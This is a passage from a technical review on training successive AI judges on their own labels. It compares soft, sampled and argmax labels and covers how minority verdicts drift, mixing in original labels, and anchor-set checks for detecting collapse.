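The researchers also measured how much the probability of the correct class varied between photographs. This spread rose over the generations too, so the added uncertainty differed between photographs, whereas label smoothing adds the same amount to each. In the temperature experiment, the spread stopped growing at a temperature of about 2.5, close to where accuracy stopped improving. But nobody compared the uncertain photographs with the ones that people disagree about, so the extra uncertainty could have been on the wrong photographs.

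Language models also may not drift the same way as the image classifiers. In Sultan's one-round experiments, distillation usually made text classifiers more confident. A judge with that tendency would lose minority verdicts over repeated rounds of soft labels, while the image classifiers would exaggerate them. I would measure the direction of drift for a new judge rather than assume it.

### Sharpened labels for 25 generations

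Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, ran the longest of these chains with deliberately sharpened labels, at 25 generations. A ResNet-18 network first trained on the correct labels for 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The model supplied half of the supervision in the next generation and all of it after that. Zhang sharpened the labels with a temperature of 0.1 before each round.

A temperature of 0.1 turns a 70/30 split into 99.98/0.02, which is practically an argmax label. The less likely verdict keeps a noticeable probability only in near ties, such as a 55/45 split, which becomes 88/12.

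Accuracy peaked early and then declined. The entropy of the predictions fell before the decline was visible. In many runs the model later stopped giving meaningful probability to some classes, and its calibration failed. The paper reports these image results in words and graphs, without a table, so it is hard to say how large the effects were or how many generations passed between the fall in entropy and the visible decline in accuracy.

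Sharpening a distribution lowers its entropy, and Zhang and Sabuncu saw entropy rise at a temperature of 1, so the sharpening is the likely reason that entropy fell here. However, Zhang did not run the same chain without sharpening, and the two studies also differ in the number of photographs, the number of classes and the length of training.

*Silent Collapse* does contain precise figures, but they all come from **text generation**, where each model writes text for the next one to train on:

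- On short children's stories, entropy fell below half its starting value in generation 4 (the median of five runs). Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, passed five times its lowest value in generation 6.
- With GPT-2, a small language model, entropy fell from 3.48 to 2.12 over the first three generations while perplexity went from 30.9 to 25.2, which is an improvement. Perplexity then doubled to 50.1 in generation 4 and reached 208 by generation 10.
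- In one of the story runs, Zhang tried to repair models from different generations. A short round of training with 0.5% real text brought perplexity to 57 for the model from generation 4 and only to 124 for the one from generation 8. With 10% real text and four times as much training, both ended below 40.

The two-generation warning depends on where the thresholds are set. When GPT-2's entropy had fallen below half, in generation 4, its perplexity was already more than twice its minimum. The useful signal was the steady decline in entropy before generation 4. The timing in the story runs also partly reflects the design, because the planned share of model-written text rose by a quarter each generation and reached 100% in generation 4.

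In the story experiments, Zhang also sharpened the models' distributions when generating text, by sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and excluding the least likely words. The runs therefore can't show what unsharpened sampling would have done.

Zhang also tested a controller that reduces the share of model-written text as entropy falls. It prevented the collapse in the story runs, with a final perplexity of 11.9. A fixed share of 27%, chosen afterwards to match the controller's average, did slightly better at 10.9. Most of the protection therefore seems to have come from the real text rather than from adjusting its share.

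When the entropy of a judge that is supposed to keep minority verdicts falls on contested pairs, the judge has already lost some of the information it was meant to preserve. For most other models, falling entropy is a warning that something else may go wrong.

### When every round brings new items

The image studies relabeled the same photographs each time, whereas many relabeling runs would use a new batch. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied that case for models that predict a number. In their theory, each model labels a fresh batch of items and the next model fits those labels exactly, using the smallest weights that will do so. There are fewer items than features, so the batch can't reveal everything the old model knew. If the features are unrelated to one another, with $m$ items and $d$ features, the average share of the original signal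 left after $g$ generations is

$$\left(\frac{m}{d}\right)^g$$

With 90 items for every 100 features, 90% of the signal remains after one generation and 35% after ten. So an exact fit stops the drift when the items stay the same, but not when they change, because the next model learns only what the new batch shows.

Zhang and Chen focused mainly on screening, which selects the most relevant features before the final model is fitted. As the labels lose their connection to the original signal, screening starts to drop features that mattered. Collecting more of the current labels doesn't help, because a larger sample only describes the already wrong labels more accurately. After enough generations, no screening method is guaranteed to do better than random selection.

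They demonstrated the effect on a dataset of 71 observations, each with 4,088 measurements of gene activity, over 100 random splits into training and test data. The new labels agreed less and less with the real labels, and three screening methods moved away from the features they had chosen with real labels. Even models trained on real labels got worse when limited to features selected from the relabeled data.

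Language models have no separate screening step, and a numerical label has no argmax or soft version, so the comparison with judges is only approximate. It is most likely to hold for rare kinds of disagreement. Suppose people choose B mainly when A lectures the user. If few responses in a new batch lecture, its labels will contain little information about that preference, even if the labeler stores every probability exactly.

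If a fixed fraction of the labels in each screening sample is real, the average signal settles at that fraction of its original strength instead of falling to zero. With one real label in ten, a tenth of the signal remains, which may be too weak to detect in a small sample.

### Language models as repeated labelers

In *CSRM-LLM*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closest to running multi-round relabeling with a language model. At the online retailer Coupang, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to judge whether a product is an exact match for a search, a substitute or irrelevant. They used 5 million human labels from Korea and about 500,000 from Taiwan. In each round, the previous model gave every training item a soft label, and the next model trained on an equal mixture of that label and the original human label.

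| Rounds of self-distillation | F1 score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.956 |
| 1 | 0.962 |
| 2 | 0.965 |
| 3 | 0.964 |

The F1 score here amounts to accuracy because each item has exactly one label. The drop in the third round is about 20 fewer correctly classified items on a test set of up to 20,000. The researchers concluded that two rounds were enough. They describe the effect as a kind of voting among the training labels, which fits Jeong and Chung's averaging.

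In one of their examples, a human rater had marked a nutritional supplement for pregnant and breastfeeding women as irrelevant to the search "pregnant woman". The model gave 78% to relevant, 18% to substitute and 4% to irrelevant. Averaging these equally with the human label gives about 39%, 9% and 52%. The mistaken label still has the highest probability, but the next model is trained much less strongly to reproduce it.

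The human labels return in every round, so this is not a closed loop. If the ideal judge had drifted ten points from the human share on a group of similar items, the mixture would reduce the gap to five points in the next round. The stable scores after three rounds are therefore weak evidence about a run in which all the labels come from the previous judge.

The scores also don't measure what happened to minority verdicts. Eight people rated each test item, and the researchers kept a label only if at least seven agreed. An item on which people split 70/30 would pass that filter only about a quarter of the time, and the majority verdict would then almost always be counted as correct, so a model that had lost every minority verdict could score perfectly.

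In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) trained an AI judge on its own scores, but only once. They first trained Llama 3 8B on 4,000 human ratings of chatbot responses, on a scale from 0 to 10. The judge's score for a response was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability it gave each one. The judge then scored 20,000 synthetic examples and was trained further on those scores.

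| RewardBench category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.933 | 0.922 |
| Hard chat | 0.550 | 0.537 |
| Safety | 0.870 | 0.870 |
| Reasoning | 0.889 | 0.924 |
| Average | 0.846 | 0.863 |

All of the gain came from reasoning, where answers are usually right or wrong. Accuracy fell slightly on both kinds of chat, and on the hard kind it was already close to the 50% expected from guessing. These differences are small and come from one judge, but they are a reason to look at contested categories separately, even after a single round.

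Averaging the scores discards disagreement before training starts. If the judge puts half its probability on 4 and half on 10, the response gets a 7, the same score as a response that the judge is certain deserves a 7. The ten rounds in *ALMA* trained the chatbot, while the judge that picked its best responses stayed the same, so the paper is not a ten-round experiment on judges.

### The comparison nobody seems to have run

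As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained successive language-model judges on argmax, sampled and soft labels and measured what happens to minority verdicts. Lin and colleagues ran four rounds of labeling and training with a judge of answers about images, but they kept only the verdicts that matched a presumed correct answer. The other experiments each cover part of the question.

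| Question about a relabeled judge | Closest experiment | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Do soft labels keep a minority share? | Image classifiers over ten or more rounds (Mobahi and colleagues; Zhang and Sabuncu) | No human split to compare the probabilities with |
| How quickly do argmax labels remove it? | Image labels at a temperature of 0.1 (Zhang) | No matching run without sharpening |
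| What do sampled labels do? | Text that models wrote for their successors (Zhang) | Sampling favored likely words |
| Do language-model judges behave like image classifiers? | Three rounds of relevance labels (Wang and colleagues) | Human labels made up half of every target |

The image experiments are good evidence that soft labels can drift, because regularization and averaging over similar items are part of training almost any network. They are much weaker evidence of how fast a judge would drift. Mobahi and colleagues started every round from random weights, which changes a model far more than briefly fine-tuning the old judge would. A judge also has a prior from pretraining, which their image networks lacked.

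## Setting up a relabeling run and checking it

Without a direct comparison of soft, sampled and argmax labels over several rounds, a developer has to choose on partial evidence and then measure the results. Most of the choices cost little, but the later checks depend on a set of human ratings from outside the loop, which is expensive to collect.

### Sorting the items

The first step is to separate items that have a right answer, which suit argmax labels, from items on which careful people differ, which suit soft labels. Low agreement between raters isn't enough to identify the second kind, because it can have other causes. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes errors, where raters fail to follow the instructions, from ambiguous items and from impossible items, which contain too little information for any verdict. It adds that managers of annotation projects often treat all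 low agreement as error, although widespread disagreement more likely points to ambiguous or impossible items. For example, if a judge has to check a summary against an article that is missing from the prompt, more votes won't help, and the developer should supply the article or drop the item.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to divide the variation in ratings between items and raters. If most of the variation comes from the items, one shared answer is plausible and some items are just hard. If most comes from the raters, and certain pairs of raters consistently accept each other's labels, people are probably applying different but stable standards. Chew and colleagues tried this on 500 pairs of sentences that four people had labeled and then reviewed. Reviewers varied slightly more than items did (standard deviations of 1.08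 and 0.97), which the paper treats as a reason to keep the disagreement. The test needs several raters on the same items, and the paper concedes that two raters may agree because they share a bad shortcut.

An easier test uses the response sets Guerdan and colleagues recommend, in which raters mark every verdict they find reasonable instead of picking one. If many raters mark both A and B, the item is open to judgment. No one can do this for a whole file, so the developer would test a sample of each kind of item and use the results to classify the rest of that kind.

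If it is unclear whether an item is open or checkable, it should get a soft label. Mistakenly giving an argmax label to an open item split 70/30 between A and B can erase B in one round, while mistakenly giving a soft label to a checkable item only carries some error forward.

### Choosing and storing the labels

For checkable items, the developer should use the reference answer where there is one and the judge's argmax label elsewhere. Argmax labels remove scattered errors, but where the judge is usually wrong, they are always wrong, so the developer needs to check a sample in every round. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model was trained on labels it had produced itself, and the accuracy of unfiltered labels for addition problems dropped from 38.0% to 3.2% over the rounds. With a filter, accuracy stayed above 96%.

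For open items, the case for soft labels is strongest when the probabilities match people's. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) collected about six new annotations for each image in two sets of digits, one deliberately ambiguous. On the ambiguous images that people disagreed about, correcting the majority label raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.4 points, and storing the whole distribution as a soft label added another 4.4 to 6.3 points.

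The ambiguous set came with labels from a model, and training on these gave worse results than training on human majority votes. With the strongest of the three networks, the KL divergence from the human distribution on contested images was 1.61 after training on the model's labels, 0.91 after majority votes and 0.48 after human soft labels. The networks were small and the pictures simple, but the results are a good reason to compare a judge's soft labels with human ratings before trusting them.

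The temperature should stay at 1 unless a fit to human ratings supports another value, and the developer has to repeat that fit for each new judge. If the interface hides token probabilities, the developer can ask the judge to state a percentage, which needs its own calibration, or sample its answer repeatedly. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives a price of $0.00156 per call for a strong judge with a short answer. At that price, labeling 10,000 pairs in both orders costs about $31. Ten draws per order cost about $312, and more if the judge reasons first.

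Whatever label goes into training, the file should hold the raw distribution, because a developer can turn it into an argmax or sampled label later but can't go the other way. For 10,000 pairs, the numbers take up less than a megabyte. Each record also needs:

- the probabilities in each order, and any probability on tokens that weren't verdicts
- the exact judge version and the full prompt
- the temperature, the number of draws and the count of each verdict
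- the original label and the round

The number of draws matters because a single verdict can easily be unusual. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated responses ten times each at a temperature of 0.7, and at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent rating for that response.

Li shows that the judge's version and prompt also affect its scores. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two models gave the same score on only 63% to 83% of items, depending on the quality they were rating. A stricter prompt for the same model moved one average by 0.15. A provider can make changes like these without notice, and a developer who has no record of the version and prompt might attribute the change in scores to training.

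Training code that accepts only one verdict per item can still approach the soft-label result by drawing a new verdict on each pass, or by cycling through stored verdicts, as Gheibi and Ghazizadeh did. If a hosted service takes a single file and runs all the passes itself, the developer can include ten copies of each pair, with seven labeled A and three labeled B. This avoids the harm from frozen samples but makes each pass ten times as long.

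### Mixing in the original labels

Keeping the original labels lets a developer put some of them back in every round. Let $w$ be their share of the training weight, $p_0$ the minority verdict's original probability, and $g(p)$ the probability that the labeler stores when the last judge gives $p$. An ideal judge that learns the average then follows

$$p' = w\,p_0 + (1-w)\,g(p)$$

With $w = 0.2$ and $p_0 = 0.30$, the original labels contribute 0.06 in every round. Soft labels have $g(p) = p$, so 0.30 stays at 0.30. If the judge has drifted elsewhere, each round removes a fifth of the gap. For argmax labels, $g(p)$ is zero below one half, so the probability falls to 0.06 at once and stays there. Labels sharpened at $T = 0.7$ take it to 0.24, 0.19 and 0.15 in the first three rounds, and it settles where

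$$p = 0.06 + 0.8\,\frac{p^{1/0.7}}{p^{1/0.7} + (1-p)^{1/0.7}}$$

which gives $p \approx 0.087$.

| Share of original labels | Soft, $T=1$ | Sharpened, $T=0.7$ | Argmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.087 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Mixing in original labels keeps the minority verdict from vanishing, but it can't make up for a bad choice of label. Keeping the minority at 0.25 with a temperature of 0.7 would take about 61% original labels.

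Mixing in original labels works better against errors that vary in direction. With 100 sampled labels per group and an exact original distribution, the spread between groups levels off at about 6 percentage points, whereas without original labels each group would end with a single verdict. Mixing also partly offsets a judge's prior. With ten soft labels per group and a prior that carries the weight of two labels and puts the minority verdict at 5%, the minority share settles at 17.5%, compared with 5% without mixing.

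Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, prove a similar result for the regularization that simplifies soft labels over repeated rounds. In their regression model, a fixed share $w$ of original labels keeps the prediction from shrinking to zero, however many rounds follow. For a pattern that one round would reduce to $d/(d+c)$ of its strength, the limit is

$$\frac{d}{d + c/w}$$

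Mixing a fraction $w$ of original labels into every round has the same long-run effect as a single round with the regularization multiplied by $1/w$. For the patterns used earlier, with $c = 0.05$, mixing in 20% original labels preserves 80% of the easy pattern ($d = 1$) and 29% of the hard one ($d = 0.1$) indefinitely. Without original labels, 61% and 2% were left after ten rounds.

The developer can either give each item a weighted average of its two labels or use a weighted sum of two losses. *PerSPL* (2026), a method for training reward models on individual users' preferences, uses weighted losses. Its first round uses only human comparisons. Later rounds add the model's own labels, which stay fixed within a round. Each round starts from a new random initialization.

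The original labels have to be distributions, or single votes spread over many similar items. Original majority votes would contribute zero to B on the hiring pair and make the loss worse. The original labels also have to cover the same kinds of item as the new batch, since old labels about refusals help little with a batch about medical advice.

### The latest judge or a frozen one

A developer can have the first judge label every batch instead of handing the labeling to each new judge. Every round then starts from $p_0$, so the recurrence doesn't compound and sampling errors don't accumulate. At $T = 0.7$, B has 0.23 in every round instead of falling below 0.01 by the fifth. Freezing the judge this way still leaves one round's worth of damage, which with argmax labels is enough to remove B.

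In a related experiment, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025, *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*) repeatedly fine-tuned an image generator and an image captioner on synthetic data made from 1,000 captioned photographs. In one version, each round, a frozen captioner wrote new captions for the generator's pictures and a frozen generator made new pictures for the captioner's text. In another, both models kept training on each other's output. The table shows the results after ten rounds. FID measures how far generated pictures are from real ones (lower is better), and BLEU measures overlap with human captions (higher is better).

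| Training | FID | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| One model on its own output | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| With relabeling by a frozen model | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| Both models keep training | 312.5 | 0.009 |

The frozen model slowed the decline without stopping it. The captioner's gain is uncertain, because the reported spreads (0.012 and 0.018) are about as large as the difference. Some of the generator's gain may have come from simply changing the captions, since just putting "#" in front of each one improved FID to 245.2.

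This experiment is very different from labeling verdicts. Its outputs were pictures and sentences, the frozen model was of a different type from the one being trained, and nobody measured a minority share. One of the baselines is a closer match. In that baseline, the model trained only on data from its original version and reached an FID of 242.1 and a BLEU of 0.039, again better than training on its own latest output. I think the experiment supports keeping one fixed model in the loop, but it doesn't show how much that would help a judge.

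A frozen judge doesn't improve as later models are trained, so it repeats its consistent mistakes in every batch. It may also label new kinds of item poorly, and a provider can withdraw a closed model halfway through a run. The argument for using the latest judge is that training can average out errors. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, analyze linear models that relabel new data in every round. Repeated rounds first remove noise from the original labels and later erase real signal, so the error falls and then rises. They derive a way to estimate the best stopping point from the data.

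Refreshing labels from the current model also takes time. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), where models learned to predict their own behavior, refreshing labels during training added 25% to 60% to the running time without improving quality. The model had changed too little in about 250 steps for its new labels to differ much.

The frozen judge is the safer default for open items, provided it matches human ratings. Its successors label only a trial batch until they pass the checks. The latest judge makes more sense for checkable items because reference answers can show whether its labels have become less accurate.

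### Forecasting a loss from one round

Running a whole chain to find out whether B survives takes a lot of compute. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) forecasts the result for small generative models by training many of them for one generation. A full run retrained a model for six rounds on 128 examples, some real and some synthetic, that included a rare type. The run failed if the model's output of the most typical rare examples ended below half its original level.

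The method first runs a few short pilot chains and saves their outputs. From these it builds training sets with different numbers of rare examples and trains a new model on each. The results show how many rare examples a model produces after seeing a given number, and exact formulas for random draws turn that into a matrix of probabilities $P_t$ for moving from one count to another. With $\mu$ as the distribution of starting counts and $h$ as the chance of failure at each final count, the risk after $G$ rounds is

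$$R = \mu P_0 P_1 \cdots P_{G-1} h$$

The forecasts missed the true six-round risk by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average for nine of ten kinds of model. The error was 16.4 points for the tenth, an image-style sampler called DDIM, because its behavior kept changing from round to round, which can't be seen in a single generation. On pictures of clothing, the error was about 3 points.

The method needed thousands of training runs, which is practical for tiny models but not for a judge. A rough version might need only three. Suppose a developer trains three judges on labels with 30%, 25% and 20% B, and the judges give B 26%, 21% and 15% respectively on new pairs. By interpolating between these points, the developer can forecast that a run starting at 30% would reach 26% after one round, 22% after two and about 17% after three. The forecast assumes that every round starts from the same base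 weights. If training continues from the previous judge, the response may change as it did for DDIM.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a category's count can stay high while its most typical members become rarer. In one clothing experiment, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Ordinary items had drifted across the boundary into the bag category and replaced them. Checks on a judge therefore have to track particular items as well as the total number of Bs.

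### Checks on an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed set of items with trusted human label distributions. Each new judge scores the set, which is never used for training. Because the items and their human labels stay the same, any change in the scores comes from the judge or from how the developer queries it. The set should include clear and contested items, with B shares from low to high, and some unusual kinds of items. Let $h_i$ be the human distribution for item $i$ and $q_i^{(t)}$ the judge's distribution after round $t$.

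The first check is the minority probability kept since round zero:

$$R_t = \frac{\sum_i q_i^{(t)}(b_i)}{\sum_i q_i^{(0)}(b_i)}$$

Here $b_i$ is the verdict that was less likely on item $i$ at the start, and it stays fixed even if that verdict later becomes the more likely one. A value of 1 means no average loss, and a value above 1 means the judge has moved towards the minority verdicts.

The second is the entropy of each item, compared with its own value at round zero. Falling entropy was an early sign of trouble in *Silent Collapse*. The average alone could miss a judge becoming certain on contested items and doubtful on clear ones, but this would lower the correlation between the judge's entropy and that of the human labels.

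The third is the KL divergence from the trusted distribution:

$$D_i^{(t)} = \sum_k h_{ik} \log \frac{h_{ik}}{q_{ik}^{(t)}}$$

Singh and colleagues choose this direction over the reverse because it heavily penalizes a judge for dropping a verdict that people gave. They overstate the contrast when they claim that the reverse is lowest when the judge puts all its probability on the leading verdict, since both directions are lowest, at zero, only when the judge's probabilities match people's exactly. The reverse is still much less sensitive to a dropped verdict. If people split 70/30 and the judge goes from 99/1 to 99.99/0.01, this divergence rises from 0.78 to 2.15, while the reverse rises only from 0.31 to 0.36. This divergence becomes infinite if the judge gives zero probability to a verdict that people gave, so the developer should set a floor on the judge's probabilities, such as 1%.

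Agreement with the majority can't replace these checks. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the model selected by the usual validation against single labels performed 34% worse than the one selected by their own method.

Small anchor sets miss subtle changes. Li's test with the new Gemini version detected the change in 7% of runs with 50 anchors. With 200 anchors, it detected the change in 100% of runs on one dataset and 83% on another, though the larger set also had four times as many checks. Scoring 200 anchors in both orders costs well under a dollar at Li's price, but the human labels cost $2,680 with 20 raters per item at $0.67 a label, the price Lee and colleagues used.

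Frequent checks also produce false alarms. When Li ran an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every new score, it raised an alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. He proposes a test that stays valid however often someone checks the scores. A run with three rounds and three checks per round needs only nine comparisons, so dividing the 5% threshold by nine is enough.

A fixed set can go stale as the items or people's standards change. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that checks its deployed judge against at least three human raters on about 300 new items each week. The team accepts a larger gap when the raters disagree more, so that it doesn't penalize the judge for hard items. The reviewers also noticed kinds of failure that the agreement scores had missed. The team adds the weekly items to its training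 pool. Doing that with an anchor set would ruin it, so a relabeling run needs a fresh sample in addition to the fixed set.

### A run of 10,000 pairs

In an illustrative run of 10,000 pairs, 6,000 have a planted error in one response, and the first judge assigns 85% probability to the right verdict on each of those 6,000. Argmax labels are correct on all of them. Sampled labels are wrong on about 900, and soft labels keep 15% probability on the wrong verdict through every round. If the judge had favored the wrong response on 300 similar pairs, argmax labels would have put 100% on the wrong verdict for all 300, and only a check against the reference answers would have revealed the errors.

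The other 4,000 pairs are open. They form 400 groups of ten similar pairs, and people split 70/30 on every pair. An ideal judge learns the average label in each group, except in the row with a prior, where the judge adds two imaginary labels with a B share of 5%. The table shows the anchor checks after three rounds, using anchors that resemble these groups. Entropy starts at 0.88 bits. The divergence uses natural logarithms and a floor of 1%.

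| Choice for the open pairs | Average B | Minority kept | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, $T=1$ | 0.30 | 100% | 0.88 | 0 |
| Sampled once per pair, latest judge | 0.30 | 100% | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Sampled once per pair, frozen judge | 0.30 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Soft, $T=0.7$ | 0.08 | 26% | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Soft, $T=0.7$, with 20% original labels | 0.15 | 50% | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Soft, $T=1$, judge with a prior | 0.19 | 65% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
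| Argmax | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.78 |

The sampled run with the latest judge keeps all of its minority probability on average, while the run at $T = 0.7$ has lost three quarters of its minority probability. The sampled run still has the higher divergence, so neither check would be enough alone.

### Finding the cause

To find out why a check has moved, the developer can compare anchors that started with different shares of B. Over three rounds with groups of ten, the three causes produce these results:

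| B at round zero | Sharpening at $T=0.7$ | Prior of 5% worth two labels | Drift from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.10 on average, spread 0.16 |
| 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.30 on average, spread 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.50 on average, spread 0.26 |
| 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.70 on average, spread 0.24 |

Sharpening pushes every item away from 50/50, except evenly split ones, which stay where they were. If the developer plots the new log-odds against the old, the points lie on a line through zero, with a slope of $1/T$ for one round. A slope below 1 means flattening. A prior pulls all the items towards the same value, so the evenly split anchors, which sharpening doesn't move, are the most useful for distinguishing the two. Drift scatters items in both directions without changing their average.

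Increasing the group size also helps distinguish the causes. With 1,000 labels per group, sharpening does as much damage as it does in smaller groups, but the effects of drift and of a prior worth two labels almost disappear. The effect of a strong prior would still be visible, so the developer should also repeat one round with new random draws. Drift will then move different items, while a prior will move the same items in the same direction.

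If the anchors show sharpening, the developer should look for a temperature below 1 or a leftover calibration step, then train once on the stored probabilities at $T = 1$. If the log-odds still spread apart, the training is causing it. If the anchors show drift, the developer should use more draws or a soft label. If they show the effect of a prior, the developer should add more original labels for the affected kinds of item. A sudden shift on all anchors may have a cause other than relabeling. Scoring them again with the stored judge version and prompt will show whether the provider or a colleague has changed something.
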